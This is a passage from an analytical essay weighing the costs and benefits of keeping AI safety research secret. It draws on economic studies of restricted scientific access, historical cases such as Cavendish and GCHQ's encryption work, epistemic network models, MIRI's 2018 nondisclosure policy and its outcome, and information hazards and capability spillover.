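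It's odd that academics reacted at all, since they could use the data for free. Williams suggests that they may have been unsure what the terms allowed. One scientist told Williams that she did not know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Many biologists also hoped to commercialise their work one day, and would then have had to negotiate a licence with Celera.

Williams can't rule out that scientists studied other genes instead, so total research may have fallen by less than 20 to 30%, or not at all. Her results also don't show that the world would have been better off without Celera, because competition from the company may have led the public project to finish sooner.

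A study of laboratory mice looks at the opposite change, from restricted to open. DuPont controlled patents on two techniques for engineering mice, Cre-lox and Onco. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), researchers had to buy costly licences and report their progress to DuPont every year. After the company signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health in 1998 and 1999, academics only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee.

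Scientists who create a new strain of mouse normally publish an article about it, and later users of the strain cite that article. In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) followed citations to 2,171 such articles, of which 130 described mice covered by the agreements. Compared with articles on the other mice, those 130 articles gained about 30% more citations a year once the agreements had time to take effect. The gain was 22% over the first three years and 43% after that.

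Most of the extra citations were from newcomers. Citations by senior scientists who had not cited a given mouse before rose by 38%, while those by earlier users rose by 13%, an increase that could be due to chance. The citing articles also contained 26% more keywords that were new to research on that mouse, but the number of keywords already in use did not rise. The agreements therefore brought in people with other questions, whom DuPont could hardly have identified in advance.

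The study's main weakness is the small number of affected mice, especially the 28 Cre-lox strains. Murray and colleagues found no sign that citations had started to rise before the agreements, but their year-by-year estimates are too imprecise to be very reassuring. In the final version of the paper, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) report no fall in the number of new strains, which might be expected if openness discouraged people from creating mice.

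The largest effects appear in a study where the materials were not secret. Biologists who want to repeat an experiment often need the same cells, and for a long time they got them by asking a colleague, which was unreliable. In the 1970s, Walter Nelson-Rees and his collaborators showed that a vigorous cell line called HeLa had contaminated dozens of other widely used lines, which cast doubt on decades of cancer research. Biological resource centres, which exist partly to prevent such contamination, check the identity of cells and microorganisms, preserve them, and supply them to any qualified laboratory.

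Important materials are more likely to end up in such a centre, so the economists Furman and Stern (2010), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, studied three collections that moved to the American Type Culture Collection, the largest centre, for reasons unrelated to their importance. Two had come under funding pressure at their home institutions, and the third's keeper had changed jobs. Furman and Stern paired 108 articles about materials in these collections with 108 similar articles from the same journals. After the move, annual citations to the articles about the moved materials rose by 57% to 135%, depending on the statistical model.

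The sample is small, and some researchers may have switched from an equivalent cell line. But the cells were already available from their previous owners, which makes the size of the effect more surprising. Scientists apparently do much more with a result when they can order the materials they need and trust what arrives. Stern told MIT News that knowledge produced by one person isn't necessarily usable by others.

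Furman and Stern also describe *Thermus aquaticus*, a bacterium that biologists found in the hot springs of Yellowstone in the late 1960s and deposited with the same centre. Nobody saw a practical use for it at the time. More than 15 years later, Kary Mullis used it to develop the polymerase chain reaction, the standard method for copying DNA, which won him a Nobel Prize. If the discoverers had shared the bacterium only with the people who seemed most likely to need it, they would not have included Mullis.

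### Cavendish's electrical papers

Economists can measure a change in access to a result only if someone eventually gains access to it. Histories of individual discoveries can cover results that were withheld for much longer, but it is harder to tell from them what would have happened if the results had been published sooner.

Henry Cavendish, an extremely shy English scientist, published two papers on electricity, in 1771 and 1776. When he died in 1810, he left about twenty packets of other manuscripts on the subject. They contained at least three discoveries that other people later became famous for.

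Henry Cavendish tested the law of electric force in the early 1770s but did not publish the result. He put a metal-covered globe inside a slightly larger hollow one, connected the two with a wire and electrified the outer globe. He then removed the wire, opened the outer globe and tested the inner one for charge. If the force between charges follows an exact inverse-square law, the charge on the outer globe exerts no net force anywhere inside it, so nothing should push charge onto the inner one. Cavendish found no charge there. From the smallest charge he could have detected, he calculated that the exponent in the law could not differ from 2 by more than 1/50. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb, who did not know about Cavendish's experiment, published his own measurements of the force in 1785, and the law is named after him.

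Cavendish also studied how well different materials conduct. He had no instrument for measuring current, so he discharged electrified jars through his own body and through tubes of salt water, and compared how strong the shocks felt. By 1781 he had concluded that current is proportional to what would now be called voltage, a relationship that Georg Ohm published in 1827. He also found that the amount of charge a device can store depends on the insulating material inside it, which Michael Faraday rediscovered in the 1830s.

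In 1849 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, saw Cavendish's manuscripts at the house of a colleague who had borrowed them from Cavendish's relatives. Thomson noticed that Cavendish's measurement of the capacity of a metal disc was within a fraction of a percent of the theoretical value. James Clerk Maxwell later spent years repeating the experiments and editing the papers, which he published in October 1879, a few weeks before he died.

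Cavendish, who was not afraid of what people would do with his findings, left results unpublished because, according to Maxwell, he "cared more for investigation than for publication". Soares gave a similar reason for MIRI's researchers spending little time on exposition.

The clearest loss was credit, which Cavendish gave up voluntarily. The loss of time is harder to estimate. Coulomb published about 12 years after Cavendish made the same finding, Ohm more than 45 years after and Faraday around 60, but these gaps are upper limits on the time lost. Nobody could produce a steady current before Alessandro Volta invented the battery in 1800, so few people could have done much with Ohm's law in 1781. But Ohm's contemporaries had batteries for more than 25 years before he published, and they could have used Cavendish's result during that time.

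Coulomb rediscovered the law of force but not Cavendish's way of testing it, which may have been lost for a century. Coulomb measured the force directly with a delicate balance, which limits how precise the answer can be. Cavendish looked for a charge that should be exactly zero, and an experimenter can make that test stricter by using a more sensitive detector. When Maxwell and Donald MacAlister repeated Cavendish's test in the 1870s, they reduced the possible error in the exponent from 1/50 to 1/21,600. In 1936 Samuel Plimpton and Willard Lawton used the same principle to reduce the possible error to about two billionths.

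Joseph Priestley had published the basic reasoning in 1767, so someone else could have thought of the experiment. But the people who rediscovered the law had little reason to look for a second way of proving it. When an outsider rediscovers a withheld result, its original methods and side observations may stay lost.

### Public-key encryption

For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to agree on a secret key. This was expensive for armies and governments, which had to deliver keys to everyone they wanted to talk to. In 1969 James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, began to wonder whether sharing a key first was necessary. He had come across a wartime report from Bell Telephone Laboratories about a scheme in which the person receiving a call adds noise to the line and subtracts it at their own end. An eavesdropper hears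 only noise, and the caller doesn't need to know any secret.

In an internal report of January 1970, Ellis showed that written messages could in principle work the same way, an idea he called "non-secret encryption". He lacked a practical mathematical operation that anyone could perform but only the recipient could undo. His colleagues found no flaw in his reasoning, but for almost four years they found no suitable operation either.

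Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had studied number theory, joined GCHQ in September 1973. A colleague mentioned Ellis's problem to him, and he solved it that evening. In a toy version of his method, the recipient multiplies two prime numbers, 5 and 7, and publishes the product, 35. A sender whose message is the number 2 raises it to the 35th power, divides by 35 and transmits the remainder, 18. The recipient raises 18 to the 11th power, divides by 35 and gets the remainder 2, the original message. Anyone who knows the two primes can easily work out the exponent 11. An eavesdropper who knows only their product must first factor it, which is easy for 35 but takes far too long if the primes have hundreds of digits.

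A few weeks later another GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others can hear. GCHQ shared the ideas with its American counterpart, the National Security Agency, but made little use of them at first, partly because computers were slow.

Academics then found all of this for themselves. In 1974, Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, thought of a way to agree on keys in public. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a better one in November 1976, essentially the same as Williamson's. In April 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT came up with a close relative of Cocks's system, now known as RSA. GCHQ said nothing in public about its own work until December 1997, the month after Ellis died.

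The secrecy delayed the rest of the world only a little. Academics caught up with Williamson in less than three years and with Cocks in about three and a half, and for part of that time the hardware was hardly ready anyway. The three GCHQ men received almost no credit for at least 24 years. Britain gained little from the secrecy, since anyone it might have kept from learning the method could read about it in 1977.

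Secrecy held back research inside GCHQ more than outside it. Diffie and Hellman's paper also proposed digital signatures, which let a reader check who wrote a message and whether anyone has altered it. The papers GCHQ released in 1997 contain nothing comparable, even though Cocks's mathematics would have supported such signatures. Academics later broke several early rivals to RSA, and in the 1980s they developed zero-knowledge proofs, which Google later used for its quantum circuits. A few mathematicians with other work to do at an intelligence agency could not have explored all of this.

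The two histories also allow a rare comparison between posing a problem in secret and posing it in public. Like Ellis, Diffie and Hellman described a kind of encryption system that they could not yet build. Ellis's colleagues needed almost four years to find a way to build one, while strangers at MIT needed about five months after Diffie and Hellman's paper came out. This is only one pair of cases, and luck plays a large part in a discovery that can take a single evening. But Cocks's speed suggests that the problem was not exceptionally hard and had just not reached the right person. It could reach him only after GCHQ hired him.

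Ellis himself defended the system in an internal history in 1987, writing that cryptographers work in closed communities which provide enough professional contact to maintain quality. That seems fair as far as criticism goes, since his colleagues scrutinised his idea and judged it soundly, but they were worse at extending it.

### How quickly do other people find a withheld result?

The waits in these two histories range from under three years to around sixty. Much of the difference probably comes from how many people were working on the same problems. By the mid-1970s, computers had begun to communicate over networks, businesses needed to protect their messages, and several academics were working on how to distribute keys. In the 1770s, very few people in Europe were making careful electrical measurements, and Cavendish was well ahead of most of them.

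To estimate how long a withheld AI safety result would stay hidden, it is therefore more useful to know how many capable people are working on the same question, and whether they have the tools to answer it, than how difficult the result is. Ellis's colleagues found his idea very strange, yet at least two groups of outsiders came up with it within seven years.

These cases can't show how often rediscovery happens. Historians know about Cavendish because his relatives kept his papers, and about Ellis because GCHQ decided to open its files. If a discoverer burned the notes, historians will hear of the discovery only if someone makes it again, and they will then take it for the first.

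### From genes and patents to AI safety

Much of the evidence concerns mice, cells and patented inventions, whereas MIRI withheld mostly ideas. Other researchers can rediscover an idea by reasoning, but they can't obtain a particular strain of mouse that way. The evidence from the First World War and the two histories is therefore a better guide to theoretical alignment work than the evidence from biology. Other AI safety research depends on things that outsiders can't easily recreate, such as a trained model, a large dataset or the software for an experiment. The studies of mice and cell lines are a reasonable comparison for that research, and they suggest that a paper published alone will lead to much less follow-on research than one published with its materials.

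The five studies do not show that stricter secrecy always does more damage. Celera's mild conditions were associated with a loss of 20 to 30%, while wartime orders backed by prison sentences had no detectable effect across the full sample. But the orders were temporary, some inventors could share their work within the war effort, and the missing citations from before 1947 may hide part of the harm. None of the studies covers a research group that withholds results indefinitely and shares them with nobody.

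Experience in biology shows that when sharing is restricted, small obstacles matter, especially unclear ones. A biologist who wasn't sure whether she could show data to her students had a reason to choose another gene. But a simple form did not stop newcomers from using DuPont's mice. An AI safety group that wants selected outsiders to build on its work would do well to tell them plainly what they may do with it.

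The effect of substitution is harder to judge. If scientists who avoided Celera's genes did equally useful work on other genes, the restriction moved research without reducing it. The same could happen in AI safety, where a researcher who can't read one group's results has plenty of other problems to work on. The field then loses the difference in value between the problem the researcher would have chosen and the one they worked on instead. That difference could be close to zero, or very large if the withheld result was crucial.

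Above all, the studies measure how much research followed, not whether it did any good. For a gene linked to a disease, more research is probably better. For a wartime radar patent, the government wanted less of it, at least by the enemy, and Gross's evidence suggests that it succeeded. Words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents became markedly more common in books and other patents only from 1945. An AI safety result with capability spillover resembles both, since later research could improve safety or advance capabilities. When DuPont's restrictions ended, newcomers did most of the extra work, using the mice in new lines of research. A safety researcher who publishes can also expect newcomers, and can't control what they work on.

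## The claim that privacy helps researchers think: MIRI's policy and its outcome

The studies of genes, mice and patents measured how restrictions hindered people who wanted to use a result. They could not detect any benefit to the people who produced it. MIRI expected such a benefit when it decided in 2018 to keep most of its results internal. Its leaders thought privacy would speed up their own researchers enough to outweigh the losses.

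By then MIRI had worked on AI for 18 years, at first under another name, and it knew of only three other teams dedicated to the technical problem of alignment, at UC Berkeley, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The work it wanted to protect had begun in 2017. Its researchers were looking for a way to build AI systems that people could understand from the outset, as an alternative to modern machine learning, which produces systems that even their makers find opaque.

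### Why MIRI wanted privacy

MIRI's staff were in a hurry because they thought that advanced AI was likely to cause a catastrophe, especially if developers built it by methods they did not understand (MIRI 2018). Recent progress in machine learning alarmed many of them, and they did not know how much time they had. Writing papers left them less time to work on the problem.

The papers also seemed to do little good. MIRI called its work "deconfusion", which meant learning to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares gave the example of infinity, which confused even the best mathematicians of 1700 when they tried to subtract it from both sides of an equation. Students today can avoid that confusion because later mathematicians worked out the concepts. Soares thought people were still confused in this way about alignment. One of the results MIRI was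 proudest of, logical induction, is a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Working AI researchers had no use for it, and Soares kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and misunderstood their purpose.

Soares compared such work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with experiments and diagrams because he could not express his intuitions about electricity and magnetism any other way. James Clerk Maxwell later put those intuitions into a few lines of mathematics. Most scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for the equations, and Soares thought the same would be true of MIRI's ideas.

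This comparison supports publication more than secrecy. Maxwell could find the equations because Faraday had published his experiments at length. Faraday knew little mathematics and could not have done Maxwell's part himself. Maxwell's version ran to 20 equations, and Oliver Heaviside, a former telegraph operator who taught himself from Maxwell's book, did much to produce the compact form in modern textbooks. Maxwell also edited Cavendish's electrical papers, but he read them a century too late to build on them. Soares was probably right that most people gain nothing from half-formed ideas, but one reader who did gain from Faraday's work was enough for it to be built on.

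Soares also complained that AI had no journal or conference for papers reporting that their authors were a little less confused than before. Such results tend to sound obvious once stated. MIRI's academic papers therefore presented theorems and left out the confusion that the theorems had cleared up, and Soares apologised for this.

MIRI's most unusual argument for privacy was that worrying about capability spillover kept its researchers from having some ideas at all. Many of them had this worry, and it took a lot of thought to find out whether a particular insight would cause spillover. According to Soares, they avoided large areas without examining them, and those areas might have contained most of the deep ideas. Researchers reported that their brainstorming went further in the closed rooms and retreats that MIRI set up, where nobody had to worry about outsiders. The new policy let them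 have an idea first and judge its danger later, before it left the organization. David Manheim, commenting under Bensinger's post, recognised the problem from biosecurity, where keeping what people think about separate from what they discuss also has drawbacks.

The claim that worry interferes with thought is plausible, but the evidence for it was what researchers said about their own thinking at events designed to help them think freely. MIRI (2020) later gave a different explanation of why small retreats, including those held by other groups, produce so many good conversations, attributing much of their energy to novelty and the fixed time limit. A closed retreat combines both with secrecy, and MIRI did not report trying to separate their effects.

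MIRI also withheld results because it couldn't withdraw them once they were published. By waiting, it could find out where an insight led, and then choose between publishing it and showing it to a few trusted groups.

This reason fits awkwardly with the claim about free thinking. By MIRI's description, the closed rooms worked because everyone knew that ideas would stay inside unless they went through a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" with everybody's active support. If release were easy and frequent, researchers would presumably start to imagine an audience again. So the difficulty of release, which makes privacy useful for thinking, also makes harmless results likely to stay private.

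The claim that privacy helps researchers think was a smaller consideration for Soares, but it impressed some readers. Ben Pace, who works on LessWrong, quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who worked alone from 1945 to 1948 and credited those years with his confidence in his own ability. But working alone also led Grothendieck to duplicate earlier work. When he reached Paris, he learned that Henri Lebesgue had worked out much of the same theory of volume more than 40 years earlier. He did his most famous work later, surrounded by collaborators. Pace thought MIRI's policy was sensible for research but very bad for building a field.

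### The costs MIRI expected

MIRI acknowledged that secrecy had drawbacks. It expected more difficulty attracting and judging new researchers, since shared work lets both sides try out a collaboration. Visitors and distant colleagues would offer fewer insights and corrections, and donors would have less information on which to judge MIRI's work. Secrecy would also create social difficulties and administrative work. If MIRI released its findings late, other people would have less time to build on them before advanced AI arrived, and might already have wasted effort rediscovering them.

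MIRI said it would work hard to offset the damage to recruitment and would probably accept most of the policy's other drawbacks in full. The exception was the lost help to other researchers, which critics of secrecy care about most. Soares was "not presently very worried" about that, because so few outsiders seemed to share MIRI's confusions or benefit from its papers. On balance, he expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research significantly.

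In the 12-step problem, if one of the four groups reads but doesn't publish, it would have to work about three times as fast as it did in the open to make up for the lost time. That is a lot to expect from privacy. But the calculation assumes that the other three groups could have used the silent group's results, which Soares doubted. If nobody else was taking the same approach, any speed-up would have been a gain.

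### When less communication helps

MIRI based its case on its own experience. A more general argument, from the philosophy of science, is that a community can do better when its members know less about one another's results.

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman (2007) imagines four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment that looks better to them, so only the last two try the new one.

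Suppose the new treatment really is better, but both trials go slightly badly. Each such result has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so the chance of getting two here is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. When all four researchers hear about both trials, even the most optimistic lowers her probability that the new treatment is better from 0.66 to 0.46. Everyone then uses the old treatment, which gives them no information about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. If the optimist had known only about her own trial, she would have dropped to about 0.56 and tried the new treatment again.

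Zollman then simulated larger groups over many rounds, comparing groups in which every researcher saw everyone's results with rings in which each researcher saw only their own results and those of their two neighbours. The rings settled on the better treatment more often but took much longer. Zollman also tested every possible pattern of connections among six researchers. With every pattern, the group found the better treatment in between 80% and 90% of runs, but the average time ranged from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand.

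In a well-connected group, a run of misleading results can persuade everyone at once, but in a ring it convinces only a few researchers. Others further away carry on with the new treatment and eventually produce better evidence, so the temporary variety of opinion protects the group.

In a later paper, Zollman illustrated this with stomach ulcers. In 1954 an American doctor, Eddy Palmer, reported that he had found no bacteria in stomach samples from more than a thousand patients. Researchers lost interest in the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, which turned out to be right, and didn't return to it until the 1980s. If fewer of them had read Palmer, perhaps someone would have persisted. But researchers who reviewed the literature concluded that the bacterial explanation had lost its support before Palmer published. They also suspect that other real examples of harm from too much communication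 may be hard to find.

The simulations also turned out to be fragile. Zollman had given the old treatment a success rate of 50% and the new one 50.1%. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about two million patients to detect that difference reliably, compared with about 800 if the new treatment worked 55% of the time. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations with success rates of up to 70%, groups of up to 100 researchers and much larger trials. Restricting communication helped only when there were few researchers, each trial was small and the two treatments were almost equally good. Otherwise it only slowed everyone down. They add that other measures can help a community with a hard question without the drawbacks of restricting communication. In the model, for example, larger trials make misleading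 results less likely.

Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that mechanisms that preserve a variety of approaches can also do harm when a community is slow to agree on a theory that works.

Evidence from outside these simulations is mixed. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) describes a programming contest in which some competitors worked without communicating and others worked openly. The isolated programmers tried a much wider range of approaches, but those who worked openly did better. The problem was fairly simple, and the paper suggests that a complex one might give the opposite result, because early success would be a poorer guide to what eventually works.

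More recently, *The Weight of Teamwork* (2026) set AI agents to search for scientific laws in 100 test problems. Agents that worked independently proposed a median of 8.5 different forms of equation, compared with 7 when all of them could communicate and only 2 when they were linked in a ring. Communication did go with less variety, though the ring, Zollman's best arrangement, had the least. But when the researchers checked whether changes in variety went along with changes in the quality of the answers, they found a clear relationship for only one of the three communication patterns. They concluded that their data did not support an explanation based on variety. (They ran this check after seeing the main results, so it is exploratory.)

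How people respond to what they read may matter more than how much they read. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) reports another simulation, in which scientists preferred to copy successful colleagues. When this preference was strong, their theories' predictions were about a quarter as varied as when it was weaker. A field with this problem could fund unfashionable approaches and still publish everything.

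*Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) describes a different way openness can backfire. In its economic models, the chance to publish partial results affects which scientists work on a problem, and if it deters an important scientist, the solution arrives later. This may happen among academics who compete for recognition, but it has less bearing on MIRI, whose researchers had already chosen their problem and were funded by donations.

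### Do the models describe MIRI?

In one respect MIRI fits Zollman's model well. Alignment in 2018 was a small field, researchers learned little from experiments, and nobody could easily tell which approach was better. Rosenstock and colleagues still found a benefit under roughly these conditions. The field has since grown a great deal, so the model fits less well now.

In the model, a missing connection hides results in both directions. MIRI's policy hid them in only one, because its researchers stopped sharing their own results but kept reading everyone else's. The policy therefore protected outsiders from MIRI's influence but did not protect MIRI from theirs. If MIRI's researchers needed protection from fashionable ideas in machine learning, they would have had to stop reading other people's papers, and they could have kept publishing their own.

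Zollman's sparse groups are also connected. In four of the five most reliable groups of six, removing any single link would have split the group in two. News of a better treatment spreads slowly in such a group, but it eventually reaches everyone. If a researcher finds the better treatment and never tells anybody, the others gain nothing from her independence. A commenter under Bensinger's post made a similar case for having several AI safety teams by pointing to NASA, which has had three teams write the same software separately, on the theory that they are unlikely to make the same mistake. The independent work helps because the spacecraft carries all three programs and follows the majority.

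MIRI may not have needed more insulation. Zollman found in his later paper that a community can also preserve variety if its members start with extreme opinions that are hard to shift. He warned that combining the two methods would "make the diversity too stable" (quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*) and leave the community worse off than either method would alone. MIRI's leaders were already confident in unpopular views and pessimistic about nearly everyone else's proposals, so they were unlikely to give up their approach because of a few discouraging papers.

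The models therefore give some support to the idea that a field needs groups that pursue their own approaches. They give much less support to a group that never shares its results, and none to the claim that people think better in private, because the simulated researchers only choose between two treatments and don't come up with ideas.

### "Largely failed"

In 2018 MIRI's staff were excited about the new research, and Soares wrote that none of them expected it to fail soon. In December 2019 they reported steady progress but disappointment with concrete results. A year later, Soares announced that the non-public project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, was hopeful enough about it to keep it as his main work.

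Soares did not know why, but he thought that he and his colleagues might have carried out the plan badly, the subject might be too hard, or the underlying theory might be wrong. They had lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly for the time they thought remained. Some staff left and others tried to rescue the project, while the leadership looked for a new strategy. By 2024 MIRI had turned mainly to policy and public communication.

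One failure is very weak evidence against secrecy. Suppose that a project this ambitious has a 5% chance of success in the open, and that privacy, if it works as MIRI hoped, raises the chance to 10%. Someone who thought it 50% likely that privacy helps should lower that estimate to just under 49% after hearing of the failure. The slow pace is slightly stronger evidence, because speed was the benefit MIRI had predicted. But nobody knows how fast the same people would have gone if they had published.

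The closest comparison is with MIRI's public research. When Evan Hubinger joined MIRI after an internship at OpenAI, he and MIRI agreed that his work would be public by default, and in 2020 he published an overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. That year, Scott Garrabrant also published a new mathematical framework for describing agents, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses under consideration. Outsiders could keep using this work after the secret project ended. However, MIRI cautioned that its public work was not typical of its research. The secret project also had a harder goal, so it would be unfair to attribute the difference in outcomes to openness.

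The failure is better evidence of a drawback of secrecy that MIRI did not list. What other researchers should do depends on which of Soares's three explanations is right. If the theory was wrong, they should stay away from it. If MIRI carried out the plan badly, somebody else should try again, and if the subject was too hard, they might wait for better tools. Outsiders learned that something had failed, but not what to avoid. If they had been able to read the theory and the code, they might have been able to tell which explanation was right.

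When failures go unpublished, researchers may waste time unknowingly repeating them, as Beren warned, but they may also drop good ideas because they assume those ideas have already failed. One outside critic complained that nobody really knew what MIRI had tried in some areas, and suspected that people were holding back odd ideas because they assumed MIRI had already tested them in secret.

MIRI had some reason to stay silent even then. Several of its researchers still had hope for the theory, and a method that fails to make AI safe could still help make it powerful. But haste was no longer a reason to avoid writing, at least for the staff leaving the project. Notes on why they had become discouraged would have been useful even without the most promising ideas.

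### Secrets between colleagues

Jessica Taylor (2021), a former MIRI researcher, writes in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that from 2015 to 2017, before MIRI announced its policy, many of her colleagues worked on secret projects about which she learned almost nothing. She says MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because a colleague on a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. Taylor also says that people discouraged her from writing a blog post about when advanced AI might arrive.

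(Much of Taylor's post is about mental health crises among people in and around MIRI and a related training organisation. A psychiatrist who replied disputed her account of their causes. The argument about the rule on asking colleagues was a separate one.)

Some readers thought the rule made no sense, because a group that wants careful people to get ahead of careless ones has to let its members talk to each other without asking permission. Others answered that armies and intelligence agencies routinely work this way. They tell each person only what that person needs to know, since even trustworthy people sometimes reveal things by accident, and they set up the rules before they have a dangerous secret, because afterwards may be too late. One reader had the impression that many MIRI researchers liked saying nothing because it spared them from working out exactly what they were allowed to say.

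That defence works for compartments in general but not very well for this rule. The rule concealed only who was working on something secret, and knowing that would hardly help anyone build an AI system. MIRI could have let people say "I'm on a secret project" without saying more. The rule was also mandatory, so it bound researchers who would rather have talked.

The rule Taylor describes also conflicts with MIRI's best argument for privacy, which was that it would let the people inside say anything to one another. With 12 researchers, one executive had to notice which of 66 possible pairs ought to talk. That requires understanding every project well enough to see connections the researchers haven't had the chance to see. GCHQ was also secretive, but it did better at connecting people in 1973, when someone mentioned Ellis's problem to Clifford Cocks.

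MIRI seems to have moved away from this arrangement. During the pandemic, many of its researchers lived and worked together in the countryside and felt that their research went faster, with quicker feedback and more changes of direction. The biggest change was abandoning the 2017 project. MIRI's listed options for the future included housing a range of approaches with some communication between them.

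A secrecy policy meant to help researchers think freely can also make it harder for them to talk to anybody else. One LessWrong user advised a friend looking for work in alignment not to accept secrets lightly, saying that people who hold them find it too much effort to talk to outsiders without giving something away, and can't explain the real reasons for their beliefs.

### What supporters can see

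Writing about military technology in 1989, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued that secrecy gradually corrupts the organisations that practise it. Experts who disagree inside a secret project can't appeal to outsiders as they could in an open one, so the dispute tends to go to whoever has more power, and mistakes survive when powerful people favour them. Kantrowitz thought secrecy could still work well for a short time, as in the Manhattan Project, because scientists recruited from open institutions bring good habits that take a while to wear off.

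A later reader of Kantrowitz added that supporters may be the last to notice a secret organisation's decline. Its old successes eventually become public and earn it a reputation, while its current failures stay hidden, so it can keep receiving money and goodwill long after its work has declined. But the US National Security Agency and many defence contractors have worked in secret for decades without obviously getting worse. Technology companies also develop products in private, though customers eventually judge the results. The NSA's record is hard to weigh because outsiders are least likely to hear about its worst failures.

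MIRI's record counts partly against Kantrowitz's claim that secrecy protects the favourite mistakes of powerful people. The failed research grew out of ideas proposed by MIRI's two leaders, Soares and Yudkowsky, and a colleague, so it was a good candidate for such protection. Yet the two leaders gave it up after about three years and said so publicly.

Supporters had to take MIRI's word for how the project was going, whether well or badly. MIRI received more than $6 million in 2020, the year its leaders gave up on the project. Some large donors may have known more than the public did, but a small donor could only decide whether to trust Soares. When a reader of a more recent appeal for funds asked what MIRI had produced and what it had cost, an employee replied that the details were missing because MIRI wanted the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one, not because it feared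 spreading dangerous ideas. The employee added that donors who wanted a clearer product should give less to MIRI. The reader had asked for very little that could be dangerous, namely the rough type of each project, the number of hours spent on it, and whether it was still active.

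## How publishing safety research could do harm

MIRI argued for secrecy partly because it hoped privacy would help its researchers think. Its staff also feared that publishing a good idea about alignment might help somebody build a dangerous system.

### What counts as an information hazard

Such a danger is usually called an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The information can be specific data, such as the genome of a lethal virus, or just an idea. Bostrom thought the suggestion of making a bomb from nuclear fission might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Even facts that anyone can look up may be hazardous to repeat, because there are countless ways to do harm and an attacker who hears about one doesn't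 have to search for it.

Dual-use research can serve both good and bad ends. Much hazardous information comes from it, but publishing it isn't always hazardous. A method that everyone already has is still dual-use, though publishing it again adds little danger. Information can also be hazardous when no one means harm. Bostrom counts among information hazards progress that leads to a technology prone to severe accidents, which is what many people in AI safety fear most.

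Bostrom's definition of an information hazard is very wide. His catalogue includes embarrassment and the loss of intellectual property, so a company that discovered its chatbot was lying to customers would face an information hazard, but it would have little claim to secrecy. Anyone arguing for withholding safety research has to point to a danger to the public, not just to the owner of the secret. Bostrom remarks that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

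Published safety research could endanger the public by speeding up capabilities research, helping people misuse AI, convincing developers that a dangerous system is safe, or ending up in the training data of later models.

### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares explained capability spillover with two examples from mathematics. One is interval arithmetic, which deals with the rounding errors that can pile up in a long computer calculation. A program that uses it keeps a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. Given a number between 1.99 and 2.01, it reports that the square root lies between 1.410 and 1.418. This takes more work than computing one square root, and the only gain is a guarantee about the error. Whoever discovered the method could publish it without worrying that it would make computers faster.

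The people who developed machine learning relied heavily on probability theory, and researchers still use it to understand their algorithms. But it can't tell a cat from a dog by itself, and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking about it much. Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat, who worked out some of its foundations in 1654 while discussing a gambling problem, could hardly have foreseen its use in machine learning.

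Soares wanted MIRI to spread insights about alignment as widely as possible if they resemble interval arithmetic, so that AI developers would adopt them, but he was much less sure about spreading them if they resemble probability theory. He thought it very hard to tell the two kinds apart in advance, and concluded that MIRI should be ready to delay publication, possibly for a very long time.

This reasoning has no obvious stopping point. Almost any deep idea might turn out to be as useful for building AI as probability theory, including most of the mathematics that MIRI's researchers learned from published books. Probability theory also took centuries to find that use. Soares conceded that spillover of this kind matters less if advanced AI is close, because a new theory would have little time to influence how people build it. He didn't want to rely on that in 2018, when his colleagues disagreed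 about how much time was left. The concession applies more strongly now, although AI systems that do research may also shorten the time between an insight and its use.

Spillover can happen faster if a safety method makes an existing system easier to use. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 report on how AI might develop beyond human level, notes that unsolved alignment problems may hold back capabilities because nobody can make good use of an uncontrollable system for automated research, although the report assumes for simplicity that researchers will solve alignment well enough. Solving those problems would therefore speed up both safety and capabilities research. Some people in the field say that any effective alignment method is almost by definition a capability, since steering a powerful system lets its owner do more with it.

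Interpretability research offers a small example. Researchers at Anthropic had studied "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what came after it. In December 2022 another group released H3, a language model design inspired partly by that work. An ordinary model compares each word of a text with every other, so doubling the text's length quadruples the work. H3 replaces this step with one for which the work only slightly more than doubles. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post, presented H3 as a real instance of a worry that had been mostly theoretical.

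One researcher replied that other papers had also credited interpretability with advances, but that none of these advances had been adopted in the leading models. But the researcher added that if very few advances last, a single one that does could matter a great deal. The reply is now somewhat dated. One of H3's designers went on to co-develop Mamba, which simplifies the same design, and Nvidia and IBM have since released language models that combine Mamba layers with ordinary ones. Still, interpretability deserves only a small share of the credit, because work on this family of designs began before Anthropic's paper and the developers might well have made the same progress without it.

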